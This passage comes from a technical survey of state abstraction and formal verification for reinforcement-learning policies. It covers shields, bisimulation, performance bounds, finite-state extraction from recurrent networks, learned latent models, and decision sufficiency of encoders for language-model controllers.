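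The paper's own method, Reintrainer, leaves the inputs exact and changes the reward. After each round of training, existing verification tools search for the strictest version of the rule that the network satisfies. If the rule requires an output above 0 and the network's output is only guaranteed to be above −5, the gap is 5. In the next round, the penalty for a violation depends on this gap and on how far the violation is inside the forbidden region. All seven networks trained with Reintrainer satisfied their rules, and their rewards were close to those from ordinary training or slightly better.

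The largest difference in reward was on the pendulum, where Reintrainer averaged −133 and Trainify −329. Trainify also used 800,000 simulator steps, while Reintrainer used 17,000. But the Trainify paper had reported −131 for its own, smaller pendulum network, so Trainify's poor score in this comparison may be due as much to the setup as to the method.

This comparison is also uneven, because Yang and colleagues wrote new rules for the mountain car, the cart-pole and the pendulum that concern single decisions, whereas Trainify was built to check whole runs. For Tora, the property is nearly the same in both papers (two of the four state variables must stay within 1.5), but the results conflict. In 2022 both the Trainify networks and the ordinary ones passed, and in 2024 both kinds failed. A different starting region or time limit could explain the discrepancy, but the later paper doesn't discuss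 it.

They also looked at Trainify's code and report that it relies on hand-written conditions for each property, although the paper implies that it reads logical formulas. This is a practical weakness because a proof is no use if someone has entered the wrong property. Yang and colleagues had found such a mistake in published results from another tool, whiRL, and whiRL's authors confirmed it.

### Coarsening the checker and leaving the policy alone

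Other designs avoid retraining altogether and, like Julian and Kochenderfer's, coarsen only the checker's model.

Vinzent and colleagues do this with predicate abstraction. Their cells are sets of states that agree on a list of yes-or-no conditions, such as "the speed is above 0.02". The checker draws an arrow from one cell to another if the network's action in at least one exact state of the first cell leads into the second. When a check fails because of a spurious counterexample, the method splits cells by adding conditions and leaves the network unchanged. The policy loses no precision, and the cells can follow whatever distinctions matter to the property. But a solver has to analyze the inside of the network to decide whether each possible arrow exists.

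Bacci and Parker split boxes until the network provably picks the same action throughout each one. This gives boxes like Trainify's without constraining the network during training. Jin and colleagues object that the repeated splitting and bounding takes a lot of computation and restricts the method to certain types and sizes of network. But the approach can handle actions with uncertain outcomes. For these, Bacci and Parker have used interval models, in which each transition has a lower and an upper bound on its probability, so that the checker can bound the probability of failure.

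### Shields

A shield also leaves the policy's inputs fine-grained. It runs alongside the policy and uses a coarse model of the dangers to block actions that are too risky. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026), the shield keeps a budget, which is the probability of breaking the safety rule that is still acceptable.

Suppose the budget is 5%. In the worst case, action A has a 10% chance of leading to a state from which even the most careful policy fails 30% of the time, and otherwise leads to safety. That uses up 3%, so the shield allows it. Action B has a 20% chance of leading to the same state, which would use up 6%. The shield blocks B on its own but allows a policy that randomly picks B two-thirds of the time and A otherwise, because that uses up 5% on average.

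Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that complies with the shield stays within the budget. The proof does not depend on the network, so the policy can be any size, and the protection already applies during training. The drawbacks are that the shield must stay on in operation and that it needs reliable probabilities for everything relevant to safety. Earlier shields mostly assumed that these probabilities were known. This one estimates them from simulator runs and uses the worst values that are statistically plausible, so its guarantee holds with a chosen confidence, which was 95% in the experiments.

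With few samples, the plausible range was so wide that the method could not build a shield for one version of Pac-Man. As the samples increased, up to 20,000 for each state and action, the reward came close to that of a shield with exact probabilities. Shields that treated the observed frequencies as the true probabilities often earned good rewards but frequently missed the required safety level when samples were scarce. Each measured safety level comes from only 15 test episodes, averaged over three training runs, so the case for the method rests mainly on the proof.

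The coarseness of the shield's model affects reward more than safety. The proof that the shield permits a nearly optimal safe policy requires the extra condition that the history of coarse states and actions determines the exact states. Otherwise, the best safe policy might act differently in two situations with the same coarse history, and the shield might be unable to certify that policy. In the extreme case, a cell may have no action that is safe in all of its states.

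### Do ever finer cells close the gap?

Repeatedly splitting cells usually shrinks the over-approximation enough for the check to give a definite answer, provided the physics is known and the policy and number of steps are fixed. However, this can require very small cells. If the distance between neighboring states doubles at every step, a cell grows about a thousandfold in ten steps, so it has to start out about a thousand times narrower than the precision wanted at the end. In a four-dimensional state space, making cells a thousand times narrower in every dimension multiplies their number by about a trillion.

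When chance is involved, splitting may not help at all. Gracia and Lahijanian (2026), in *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions*, note that finer cells sometimes make the bounds on a probability worse. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model in which each action leads to the possible next states with certain probabilities. In an uncertain MDP, only a set of possible probabilities is known.)

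In an invented example, a robot stands somewhere in the first 10 centimeters of a line, and a gust pushes it forward 0 to 100 centimeters, with every distance equally likely. The probability that it stops short of the 50-centimeter mark is between 40% and 50%, depending on where it started.

Now a checker divides the line into 10-centimeter cells and the pushes into 10-centimeter ranges. Each range has a probability of 10% and can carry the robot into either of two neighboring cells. An interval model records the lowest and highest probability for each cell separately, which gives 0 to 10% for the first cell and 0 to 20% for each of the next nine. The model therefore allows the robot to stop short of the mark with a probability of 90%, if the first cell gets 10% and the next four get 20% each, or with a probability of 0, if the five cells just beyond the mark get 20% each.

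With 1-centimeter pieces and a starting position known to the centimeter, the true probability is between 49% and 50%. The interval model now assigns most cells a probability between 0 and 2%, and by the same reasoning the total can be anything from 0 to 99%. The bound on the total has become wider even though each cell's interval has become narrower.

A set-valued model instead records which cells each range of pushes can lead to. Only one range can end on either side of the mark, so the bounds are 40% to 50% on the first grid and 49% to 50% on the second, which is exactly right.

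Gracia and Lahijanian prove the general version. When the checker computes transitions from where each piece can lead, set-valued models converge to the true probability as the cells shrink, but interval models are not guaranteed to. For convergence, it is sufficient that the set of probability distributions the model allows for each cell and action shrinks toward a single distribution. An algorithm that keeps refining the cells then stops after a finite number of rounds, and both the controller's distance from the best possible and the gap between the bounds are within the designer's chosen tolerance. Interval models can also converge if the bounds on the transition probabilities are the tightest possible, which earlier work achieved under restrictive assumptions such as linear motion or additive Gaussian noise.

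The theorem assumes that the designer knows the system and computes the controller from the model. It doesn't cover a loop like Trainify's, which trains a new network after every split. The policy then changes along with the grid, so finer cells may tighten the analysis while the policy's behavior gets better or worse.

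## Merging states that behave alike: performance bounds and learned discrete codes

A grid groups states that lie close together. But neighboring states can behave very differently, such as a car's positions just before and just after the edge of a cliff, and distant states can behave the same. State aggregation treats a group of states as one state when learning or planning, and a designer can choose the groups by behavior instead of position. Grouping by behavior often needs far fewer cells than a grid. It is hard to decide which states are alike enough to merge, and to work out what a check of the merged system proves about the real one.

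### Three criteria for merging

Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, sorted earlier proposals into five criteria. The main ones are:

- **Same rewards and transitions.** For every action, the two states give the same reward and the same probability of moving to each cell. Such states are bisimilar, and the relation between them is a bisimulation.
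- **Same action values.** The value of an action is the total reward one can expect after taking it and acting optimally from then on. Two states may merge if every action has the same value in both.
- **Same best action.** Two states may merge if the same action is optimal in both, whatever it earns.

Suppose a robot can enter one of two rooms, each with a chest that it can open or leave shut. If the first chest holds 1 coin and the second holds 10, opening is the best action in both rooms. But a planner that merges the rooms into one state can no longer tell which room to enter.

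Now suppose the first chest always holds 5 coins, while the second holds 10 coins half the time and otherwise explodes. If an explosion earns nothing, opening the chest has a value of 5 in both rooms, so merging the rooms loses no expected reward. But the merged model can't be used to compute the risk of an explosion, and only bisimulation keeps the rooms separate.

Bisimilar states can be found by repeated splitting. The algorithm first groups states into cells by whether they give the same reward for every action. It then splits any cell containing two states with different probabilities of entering some other cell, and repeats this until nothing splits.

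*Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) uses a test problem that shows how much this can reduce the number of states. An agent moves left, right or up in a grid 10 squares high and 4 wide, and earns a reward for reaching the top row. The splitting separates one row after another but never two squares in the same row, because the column makes no difference. It ends with 10 cells instead of 40, and would end with 10 however wide the grid was.

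Merging bisimilar states preserves what a closed-loop check needs, provided that merged states also have the same safety label. Under any policy that acts on cells, every sequence of cells then has the same probability in the merged model as in the original, so a safety proof for one also holds for the other. Zhang, Luo and Baltieri (2026) generalize such arguments in *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that the strictest of Li and colleagues' criteria amounts to merging bisimilar states, and show how safety properties, value functions and measures of similarity transfer between the original and merged systems when the merge preserves the dynamics. They also point out that equal values are a weaker condition, because differences in immediate and future rewards can cancel out in the total.

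### When the past starts to matter

Merging states that are not bisimilar can make the process depend on its history. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with five states. In state 1, action a leads to state 2a and action b leads to state 2b. Action a then leads from 2a to state 3 with no reward, and from 2b to state 4 with a reward of 1. If 2a and 2b are merged into a single state 2, the result of taking action a there depends on which action was taken in state 1.

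In the merged system, action a in state 2 leads to state 3 if the previous action was a, and to state 4 if it was b. A Markov decision process can't express this, because its probabilities depend only on the current state and action. To build one anyway, the designer has to average over the merged states. With equal weights, action a in state 2 leads to states 3 and 4 with a probability of 50% each and earns 0.5 on average. A planner using this model rates the two first actions equally, although the second step actually earns 1 after b and nothing after a.

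Taking the weights from data doesn't solve the problem. If the data come from a policy that chose action a nine times out of ten, the model predicts a reward of 0.1. That prediction is wrong for a new policy that chooses action b more often.

The same averaging can invalidate a safety check. The grid-based checkers described earlier would list both state 3 and state 4 and remain sound, but an averaged model can overestimate or underestimate the risk. If state 4 were unsafe, the model with equal weights would estimate the risk of action a at 50%, while the real risk is either 0 or 100%, depending on the first action.

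### How much reward an approximate merge can cost

Exact criteria often merge nothing. In another of Abel and colleagues' test problems, with 100 states and random transitions, no two states had identical action values. They therefore let states merge if, for every action, the optimal values differ by at most ε. They plan in the merged model, apply the resulting policy to the original system, and prove that the loss from any starting state is at most

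2ε / (1 − γ)².

Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes a reward t steps ahead count only γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can earn more than 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) in total. The proof has three steps:

1. The merged model averages over values that differ by at most ε. The same error can recur at every later step, so the model's action values are off by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ).
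2. The policy takes the action that looks best in the merged model. The model may overrate this action by ε/(1 − γ) and underrate the truly best one by the same amount, so one decision can cost up to 2ε/(1 − γ).
3. The policy may make such a mistake at every step. Adding up the discounted costs divides by 1 − γ once more.

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the policy loses at most 0.02/0.01 = 2, out of a possible total of 10. With the same ε and γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.02/0.0001 = 200, which is more than the possible total of 100 and so guarantees nothing. To guarantee a loss of at most 1 out of 100 at this discount factor, ε would have to be 0.00005. The guarantee therefore weakens quickly in tasks where the distant future matters.

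Abel and colleagues also derive a bound for states whose rewards and transition probabilities differ by at most ε. One can check this condition without knowing the optimal values, but the bound is much looser:

2ε · (1 + γ(n − 1)) / (1 − γ)³,

where n is the number of original states. With 100 states, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, it comes to about 1,800, out of a possible total of 10.

Measured losses were much smaller than the bounds. The experiments used γ = 0.95, so the maximum total reward is 20 and the first bound becomes meaningless at ε = 0.025. In a 626-state problem where a taxi picks up and delivers passengers, values of ε between 0.02 and 0.025 reduced the number of states without reducing the reward, although the bound would have allowed a loss of 16 to 20. Above that range, the reward began to fall. Abel and colleagues explain that once merging hides information the taxi needs, it can't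 finish the job and earns nothing. In the random problem, many policies are nearly optimal, and the reward declined gradually.

These merges required solving the original problem first, so they don't help if the aim is to reduce the computation needed for planning. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, tried to avoid this by reusing abstractions from solved problems in related new ones. The requirement matters less if the aim is a policy that is easier to check, because the coarse policy can still be useful after the detailed problem has been solved.

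### Refining while learning

Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, proposes a rule for when to switch to finer cells. It rests on a theorem that the error in the learned values is at most

(learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ).

The learning error measures how far the current values are from solving the coarse problem. The abstraction error measures the largest difference, in rewards and in where actions lead, between a state and the states that represent it.

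Suppose γ = 0.9, the learning error is 0.5 and the abstraction error is 0.1. The bound is then 6, and more practice with the same cells can lower it to 1 at best. Rosas recommends refining the cells once the learning error falls to about the size of the abstraction error, at which point the bound here is about 2. Further practice would improve little after that. Unlike Trainify's splitting, this rule is based on reward, so refinement may stop while a safety property still fails, or continue after the property holds.

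To vary the resolution smoothly, Rosas uses rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with how much detail a compressed signal must keep to stay within a given error. The algorithm minimizes

information kept about states + λ · information kept about actions + β · distortion,

where distortion measures how differently the merged state-action pairs behave. A small β gives coarse cells and a large β gives fine ones, while λ sets how strongly to compress the actions.

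Compressing actions along with states allows merges that the earlier criteria forbid. For example, a walking robot alternates between standing on its left leg and its right. In both states it should move the free leg forward, but doing so requires a different motor command in each. An encoder that also relabels the actions can merge the two states.

The method has drawbacks for checking. Its encoder may be random (deterministic encoders are a special case), so the same state can get different codes, and the action is then no longer constant on a cell. The theorem also uses the worst-case error, while the algorithm minimizes the average error, which bounds the worst case only under further conditions. Rosas reports near-optimal rewards under strong compression, but only in problems small enough that a value can be stored for every state.

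### Reducing a recurrent network to a small machine

Comparing states one by one is impossible when the input is a camera or game image, so researchers train an encoder to find the cells. If the policy has memory, rounding the input alone doesn't make it possible to list the policy's action for every case. A recurrent network's action also depends on its hidden state, a list of numbers it passes from each step to the next.

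Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, turn both the input and the memory into discrete codes:

1. Train a recurrent network in the usual way. Then run it and record its hidden states and the features it computes from each image.
2. Train two small networks, called quantized bottleneck networks, one for the hidden states and one for the features. Each compresses a recorded list of numbers into a code whose entries can only be −1, 0 or 1, then reconstructs the original list from the code.
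3. Insert both into the policy, so that features and memory have to pass through the codes.
4. If the score drops, train the combined network to reproduce the original's action probabilities.
5. Run it, record every code and transition that occurs, and merge the states that behave identically.

The last step is a standard minimization procedure that merges equivalent states in a deterministic machine, as bisimulation does in a probabilistic one. The result is a Moore machine, which has a finite number of states, a fixed action for each state, and a table that gives the next state for each pair of current state and observation code.

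Training through a rounding step is hard because a small change in the step's input usually leaves its output unchanged, so the training algorithm gets no direction for its adjustments. Koul and colleagues use the common trick of computing the adjustments as if the rounding were not there. They still could not train good discrete policies for Atari games from scratch, so they start from an already trained network. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020) explains that the conversion does not depend on how that network learned its task.

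They tried the method on six Atari games, with four combinations of code lengths each. The ranges below cover those four runs.

| Game | Original score | Score with codes | States before merging | States after merging | Observation codes after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
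| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

The machines made it easier to spot habits that are hard to see by watching the games. In Pong, each observation code leads to the same state regardless of the previous state, so the policy makes no real use of its memory. In Bowling and Freeway there is only one observation code, so the policy ignores the screen. It plays Freeway by always moving up, and Bowling by making some opening moves and then repeating a fixed sequence. Ignoring the screen works because the experiments used deterministic versions of the games, and it might fail in a less predictable setting.

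Breakout shows how a learned encoder can fail. After clearing the first board, the player has to press the fire button to continue. The original network does this, but the version with codes never does, and the game times out. Koul and colleagues had added random moves to the recorded runs to make them more varied, but such moments were still so rare that the bottleneck networks reconstructed them poorly.

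They also tested the method on problems where the smallest correct machine is known. In an artificial task with four hidden modes, 11 of 12 runs recovered that machine exactly. The other run chose the right action 98% of the time, but its machine had 50 states instead of 10. In a test with binary strings, a network had learned a rule that needs only four states. A longer code recovered those four, while a shorter one gave a machine with 115 states and an accuracy of 96%. So a few coding errors can make a machine much harder to read.

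Even the small machines don't prove how the network will behave, because their tables contain only the transitions that occurred in the recorded runs. In the Atari experiments, the feature code had at least 100 entries with three possible values each, which allows at least 3¹⁰⁰ (about 5 × 10⁴⁷) combinations. A new image can produce a code that is not in the table. Koul and colleagues had not yet worked out what the codes for the Atari games mean and left the analysis of formal properties to future work.

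Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, took that step for environments that are discrete and fully known. They quantize only the memory. In one illustration, the memory has three entries with three possible values each, which gives 3³ = 27 possible codes. They then query the network for its choice at each memory state and observation, which produces a finite-state controller. They can combine this controller with the model of the environment and check the result against a property of whole runs.

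### Learning a model of an unknown environment

Often nobody has a model of the environment, only a simulator or a robot to run. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, learn the model together with the cells. They use runs of a trained policy to learn an encoder that turns each state into a binary code, a model that gives the probability of each next code, and a simplified policy that acts on codes.

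Some bits encode labels such as "unsafe", so a cell never mixes safe and unsafe states. A model checker can then compute how likely the simplified policy is to fail in the learned model. The strings were 9 to 16 bits long, which gives 512 to 65,536 possible codes and keeps the model small enough for a model checker to handle.

To carry the result back to the real environment, one has to know how wrong the model is. Training an encoder to predict the next observation does not ensure a faithful model. Zhang and colleagues prove that a merge that preserves the dynamics always allows this prediction, but successful prediction doesn't imply that the dynamics are preserved. Delgrange and colleagues instead measure a transition loss L. At each state that the simplified policy visits, they compare the true probabilities of the next code with the model's, and take the largest difference for any set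 of codes. L is the average of these differences. For the probability of reaching a labeled state, the average error of the model is then at most

γL / (1 − γ).

Nobody knows the true probabilities, so L has to be estimated from samples. At every step of a run, one notes which code came next and records 1 minus the probability that the model had given it. To get within 0.01 of the long-run average of these numbers with 99.5% confidence, one needs about 33,400 steps, however large the state space is. (The calculation treats the recorded steps as independent draws.)

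This estimate is a valid upper limit on L, but it can be far too high when the model contains a lot of randomness. For example, if the next code depends on a fair coin flip and the model correctly gives each outcome a 50% probability, each step still contributes 0.5 to the estimate, even though the model is perfect.

Unlike the grid-based checks, the method needs no equations of motion, but it assumes bounded rewards and an ergodic environment. In an ergodic environment, the system keeps returning to the same states, and its long-run behavior doesn't depend on where it started. Tasks that restart after each attempt satisfy this. The guarantees cover only the simplified policy, so that policy has to run in the real system together with its encoder, just as a rounded controller has to keep its rounding step.

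In the 2021 version, the encoder tended to collapse during training, mapping nearly all states to a few codes. With ordinary replay of past experience, it ended up using only two codes for the cart-pole. Delgrange and colleagues prevented this by adding terms to the training objective and replaying rare cases more often.

Two years later, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, replaced the training objective with one based on the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another by moving probability. The new objective includes the quantities in the bounds, whereas the earlier version minimized a substitute for them. Training no longer suffered from collapse and took up to ten times fewer steps. The simplified policies recovered the rewards of the originals on five standard control tasks. Policies that react strongly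 to noise, such as those for simulated robots, were much harder to simplify.

### What the bounds are worth in practice

For each task, the 2023 paper gives the estimated transition loss and the failure probability computed in the model, with γ = 0.99. The fourth column of this table applies γL/(1 − γ) to those losses.

| Task | Codes | Transition loss L | Bound on the average error | Computed failure probability (discounted) |
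|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 512 | 0.40 | 39.6 | 3.2% |
| Mountain car | 1,024 | 0.38 | 37.8 | 0% |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.65 | 64.3 | 0.2% |
| Lunar lander | 16,384 | 0.13 | 13.0 | 7.0% |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.54 | 53.4 | 3.5% |

Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so a bound of 13 or 64 provides no information. To limit the average error to 5 percentage points, L would have to be about 0.0005, roughly 260 times lower than the best value in the table. The bounds are this large because, as in Abel and colleagues' bound, a small error in each prediction can add up over about 100 steps.

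The models may still be much better than these bounds suggest, because the estimate of L counts genuine randomness as error. Delgrange and colleagues also compared the discounted reward that each model predicts from the start with the reward the policy earned. The two differed by 0.04 for the lunar lander and by between 2.2 and 4.3 for the other tasks. This is some evidence for the lunar lander model, but it doesn't directly test the failure probability, since a model can predict the reward accurately and still give the wrong probability of failure.

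The failure probabilities are discounted, so a failure after 100 steps counts only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, as much as an immediate one. The real chance that the cart-pole fails before the end of an attempt could therefore be well above 3.2%, even if the model were exact.

The guarantee also applies to the average error over the states that the simplified policy visits, but we usually care about performance from the starting state. If every attempt begins in the same state and lasts 200 steps, that state accounts for one visit in 200, so the error there could be 200 times the average without violating the bound.

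For two states with the same code, the 2021 paper has a separate bound on how differently they can behave:

γL / (1 − γ) · (1/p + 1/p′),

where p and p′ are the shares of time that the policy spends in each state. If both make up one step in a million, the average bound grows by a factor of two million. In a truly continuous environment, the share of any exact state is normally zero, and the bound is infinite. A rare hazard thus barely changes the measured loss, and the guarantee is weakest for the states that the policy seldom visits.

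## When merged situations need different actions

Merging a rare hazard with an ordinary situation does no harm if the same action is safe in both, as with a thermostat that doesn't distinguish a burning room from a hot afternoon. Merging becomes a problem when no action, and no random mix of actions, is acceptable in every situation that a cell contains. The encoder has then removed a distinction that safety depends on, and further training of the policy can't restore it.

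Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, state this condition exactly. A system chooses among m actions, and each action has an expected loss between 0 and 1 in each situation u. The regret of action j, written e_j(u), is its loss minus the loss of the best action in that situation. A mix takes action j with probability q_j. For a cell C, the lowest worst-case regret that any mix can achieve is

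Γ(C) = min over mixes q of [ max over u in C of ( Σ over j of q_j · e_j(u) ) ].

The cell C passes when Γ(C) ≤ ε, where ε is the regret the designer tolerates. If the cell can pass with a single action, it has a common safe action.

Regret leaves out harm that nothing could have prevented. If a car is going to crash whatever it does, the least bad action has zero regret, so a cell can pass even if it includes situations where a crash is unavoidable. A designer who wants an absolute limit can put the losses themselves into the formula. A mix of actions limits only the expected regret, because the system takes one action on each occasion and that action may be the harmful one.

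### Average loss and worst-case loss

Suppose a vehicle's encoder gives the same coarse input for a clear road and for a road with an obstacle.

| Situation | Probability | Regret of continuing | Regret of braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 0.001 | 1 | 0 |
| Clear road | 0.999 | 0 | 0.1 |

Continuing has an average regret of 0.001 × 1 = 0.001, and braking has 0.999 × 0.1, or about 0.1. Training that minimizes average regret therefore produces a policy that always continues and hits the obstacle every time there is one. Measured by average regret, the merge appears to do almost no harm.

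A policy that brakes with probability p has a regret of 1 − p at the obstacle and 0.1p on the clear road. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at p = 1/1.1, or about 0.91. This lowers the worst-case regret from 1 to about 0.09, but it also raises the average regret to about 0.09, and the vehicle still drives into one obstacle in eleven. A designer who can't accept that has to split the cell or make the vehicle brake every time.

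Li and Shen prove that Γ(C) is also the largest average loss that the merge can cause, whatever the frequencies of the situations in the cell. In this example, the maximum occurs when one road in eleven has an obstacle, because continuing and braking then both have an average loss of 0.09. Γ(C) therefore still bounds the average loss if obstacles become more common than they were in the data. The average loss in the data can understate this risk, because it is guaranteed only to be at least Γ(C) times the probability of the rarest situation, and that product is less than 0.0001 here. The performance bounds for merged states have the same weakness when they average over the states that a policy visits.

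### Conflicts that don't show up in pairs

A checker might compare the situations in a cell two at a time and ask whether each pair has an acceptable action in common. This can miss a conflict. In an example from Li and Shen, three requests to a language model share a code, and the model can ask for clarification, decline or assist. The regrets are:

| | Ask | Decline | Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
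| Request 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Request 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Request 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Declining is wrong for request 1, assisting is wrong for request 2, and asking is wrong for request 3. Each action suits the other two requests. For each request, the regret of a mix is the probability that it picks the wrong action. These three probabilities add up to 1, so the largest is at least 1/3. Choosing each action equally often makes all three equal to 1/3.

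With m actions, a checker only has to examine groups of up to m situations. Any larger conflict contains a minimal one, meaning a conflict that removing any one situation resolves, and a minimal conflict contains at most m situations. For single actions, this holds because if every action fails somewhere in the cell, we can pick, for each action, one situation in which it fails, and those situations already conflict. For mixes, the proof uses Helly's theorem, which implies that if every m of a finite collection of convex sets in m − 1 dimensions share a point, then all of them do. With three actions, checking 96 situations therefore means examining 4,560 pairs and 142,880 triples. Pairs alone are enough if each situation has a single best action and the tolerance is less than half the smallest gap between a best and a second-best action.

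The minimal conflicts also determine how many outputs an encoder needs. Li and Shen treat this as a coloring problem. Each situation gets a color, which stands for the encoder's output, and no minimal conflict may have all its situations in one color. The encoder needs as many outputs as the smallest number of colors that works. The three requests above need two outputs, for example one for requests 1 and 2 and another for request 3. A designer who replaces a failing encoder has to consider the conflicts among all situations, since the new encoder may merge some that the old one kept apart.

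With m actions, an encoder never needs more than m outputs, because it can output the name of the best action. But then the encoder makes the decision, and the policy that reads its output is trivial to check. Any mistake would be in the encoder, where listing the policy's outputs won't find it.

### Missing information, restricted rules and imperfect fitting

A controller can also perform badly although its input contains all it needs. Li and Shen separate the causes by comparing four average losses. They tested this on controllers that choose whether a language model asks, declines or assists, after which the model writes the response. The controllers see features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. These are the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, with another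 language model scoring the responses:

| Controller | Average loss with 2 features (layer 17) | Average loss with 16 features (layer 19) |
|---|---|---|
| Best choice with full information | 0.338 | 0.338 |
| Best possible rule using the features | 0.494 | 0.398 |
| Best rule of an allowed type | 0.530 | 0.444 |
| Rule obtained by fitting | 0.541 | 0.466 |

The difference between the first two rows is the information gap, the loss due to what the features leave out. The difference between the second and third rows is the loss from restricting the controller to simple rules, which here use a weighted sum of the features to set the probability of each choice. The difference between the last two rows is the loss from imperfect fitting.

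With two features, the fitted rule loses 0.203 more than the best choice with full information, and missing information accounts for 0.156 of that. Better fitting could recover only 0.011. With 16 features, less than half of the excess comes from missing information. Restricting the form of the rules adds 0.047 to the loss, and letting them also use combinations of two features would cut that to 0.007. A rule kept short so that people can read it can therefore fail to use information that the encoder has preserved.

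### Two features of a small language model

The main experiment used a different model, SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters. Li and Shen trained two sparse autoencoders on it, each with 16,384 features. The controller received only the text of the current policy (written rules about which requests to help with) and whether each of two selected features was on or off, which gives four possible codes. Two people rated the responses for safety, adherence to the policy, usefulness, factual accuracy and overall quality. Safety and adherence each counted for 30% of the score.

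The 96 test situations came from eight policy areas that had played no part in selecting the features. The information gap was 0.1166 with one autoencoder and 0.1082 with the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the policy text, the gaps were 0.1484 and 0.1334, so supplying it removed only about a fifth of the loss. More features removed more:

| Features | Possible codes | Gap, first autoencoder | Gap, second autoencoder |
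|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.1166 | 0.1082 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.0972 | 0.0523 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.0647 | 0.0122 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 0.0159 | 0.0000 |
| 32 | about 4.3 billion | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |

The zeros are less impressive than they look because, with so many possible codes, most test situations can have their own, and a rule chosen with knowledge of the ratings can then memorize the best action for each. In the same test on Phi-4-mini, another small model, 32 features and the policy text gave each of the 96 original test situations its own combination. This result doesn't show how a controller would handle a combination it had never seen.

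One pair of requests shows what a gap means in practice. The policy allows the model to help people write about accommodations for disabilities, including scheduling accessible meetings and referring requests to the right office. It forbids fabricating medical documents. One request is for a respectful acknowledgment, accessible meeting formats and a referral. The other is for a fake letter from a clinician, to obtain approval without a review. Both selected features are off in both cases, so the controller receives identical inputs. The raters' scores give these losses:

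| | Ask | Decline | Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate request | 0.350 | 0.525 | 0.000 |
| Fake letter | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.800 |

If both requests are equally common, a controller with full information would assist with the first and decline the second, for an average loss of 0.05. If it has to treat them alike, its best choice is to decline both, for an average loss of 0.3125. It then avoids writing the fake letter but also refuses to help someone with a legitimate request.

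The mix that minimizes worst-case regret declines with probability 4/7 and assists with probability 3/7, which brings the regret to 0.30 for each request. But it would also write the fake letter three times out of seven. A small worst-case regret is therefore a good safety standard only if the losses reflect how bad each outcome is. If the system must never fabricate a document, the designer has to give fabrication a far larger loss than an unhelpful refusal, or rule it out before computing any mix.

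Li and Shen chose this pair as an illustration after looking at the data. They also searched for a natural example of three requests that conflict as a group even though any two are compatible, but their candidate did not hold up in repeated tests. Nobody knows how common such conflicts are outside constructed cases.

The measured gaps don't give the probability of an unsafe response. They were 0.0521 and 0.0312 on the safety ratings alone, and about 0.20 on adherence to the policy. The true gaps may also be smaller, because the raters saw only one recorded response for each situation and action, and picking the lowest of several noisy scores makes the best choice look better than it is. For example, if two actions each have a loss of 0 or 1 with equal probability, both have an expected loss of 0.5, but the lower of two recorded losses averages 0.25. The benchmark with full information benefits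 most from this, because it picks the lowest score separately for each situation.

Two on/off features can carry four outputs, which should be enough. An encoder that could sort the 96 situations freely, without the policy text as an extra input, would need three outputs to keep every regret at or below 0.2, and two at a tolerance of 0.3. The selected features failed because they draw the wrong distinctions. Li and Shen ranked the features one by one and took the top two, so a better pair may exist. The comparison can't show whether the missing distinctions were lost in the language model, the autoencoder, the selection of features, or the reduction of each feature to on or off.

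### Details that don't affect reward

When a system learns its own encoder, the training objective determines which distinctions the encoder keeps. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on world models, which are learned models that predict the consequences of actions. Some world models predict only what a planner needs to earn reward. The survey points out that two histories can lead to the same predicted reward but differ in something that determines which action is safe. A feature's irrelevance to reward is therefore no evidence that it is irrelevant to safety.

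Suppose a warehouse robot earns a point for each box it delivers and loses none for frightening or injuring someone. If it can get past a person beside the shelf as quickly as it can get past a stack of crates, the difference doesn't affect its points, so reward alone does not train its encoder to distinguish them. Adding a penalty for injuries to the training objective would make the difference count, but if people rarely stand there, the penalty will hardly change the average, as with the obstacle on the road.

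Training an encoder to reproduce the whole image doesn't solve the problem either. Wang and colleagues describe experiments in which models used much of their capacity on predictable but irrelevant backgrounds, leaving less for what the task required. They propose judging a model by whether its errors change a decision that matters for safety, such as which plans count as feasible or which plan ranks as safest. By this standard, a small error in the position of a hand may matter more than a large error in the color of the floor.

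The experiments in the survey only partly support this mechanism. They mostly measured task performance, and a background that lowers the reward is not necessarily a hazard. The survey found no proof of which internal features represent physical dangers in systems operating in uncontrolled settings.

### Remembering earlier observations

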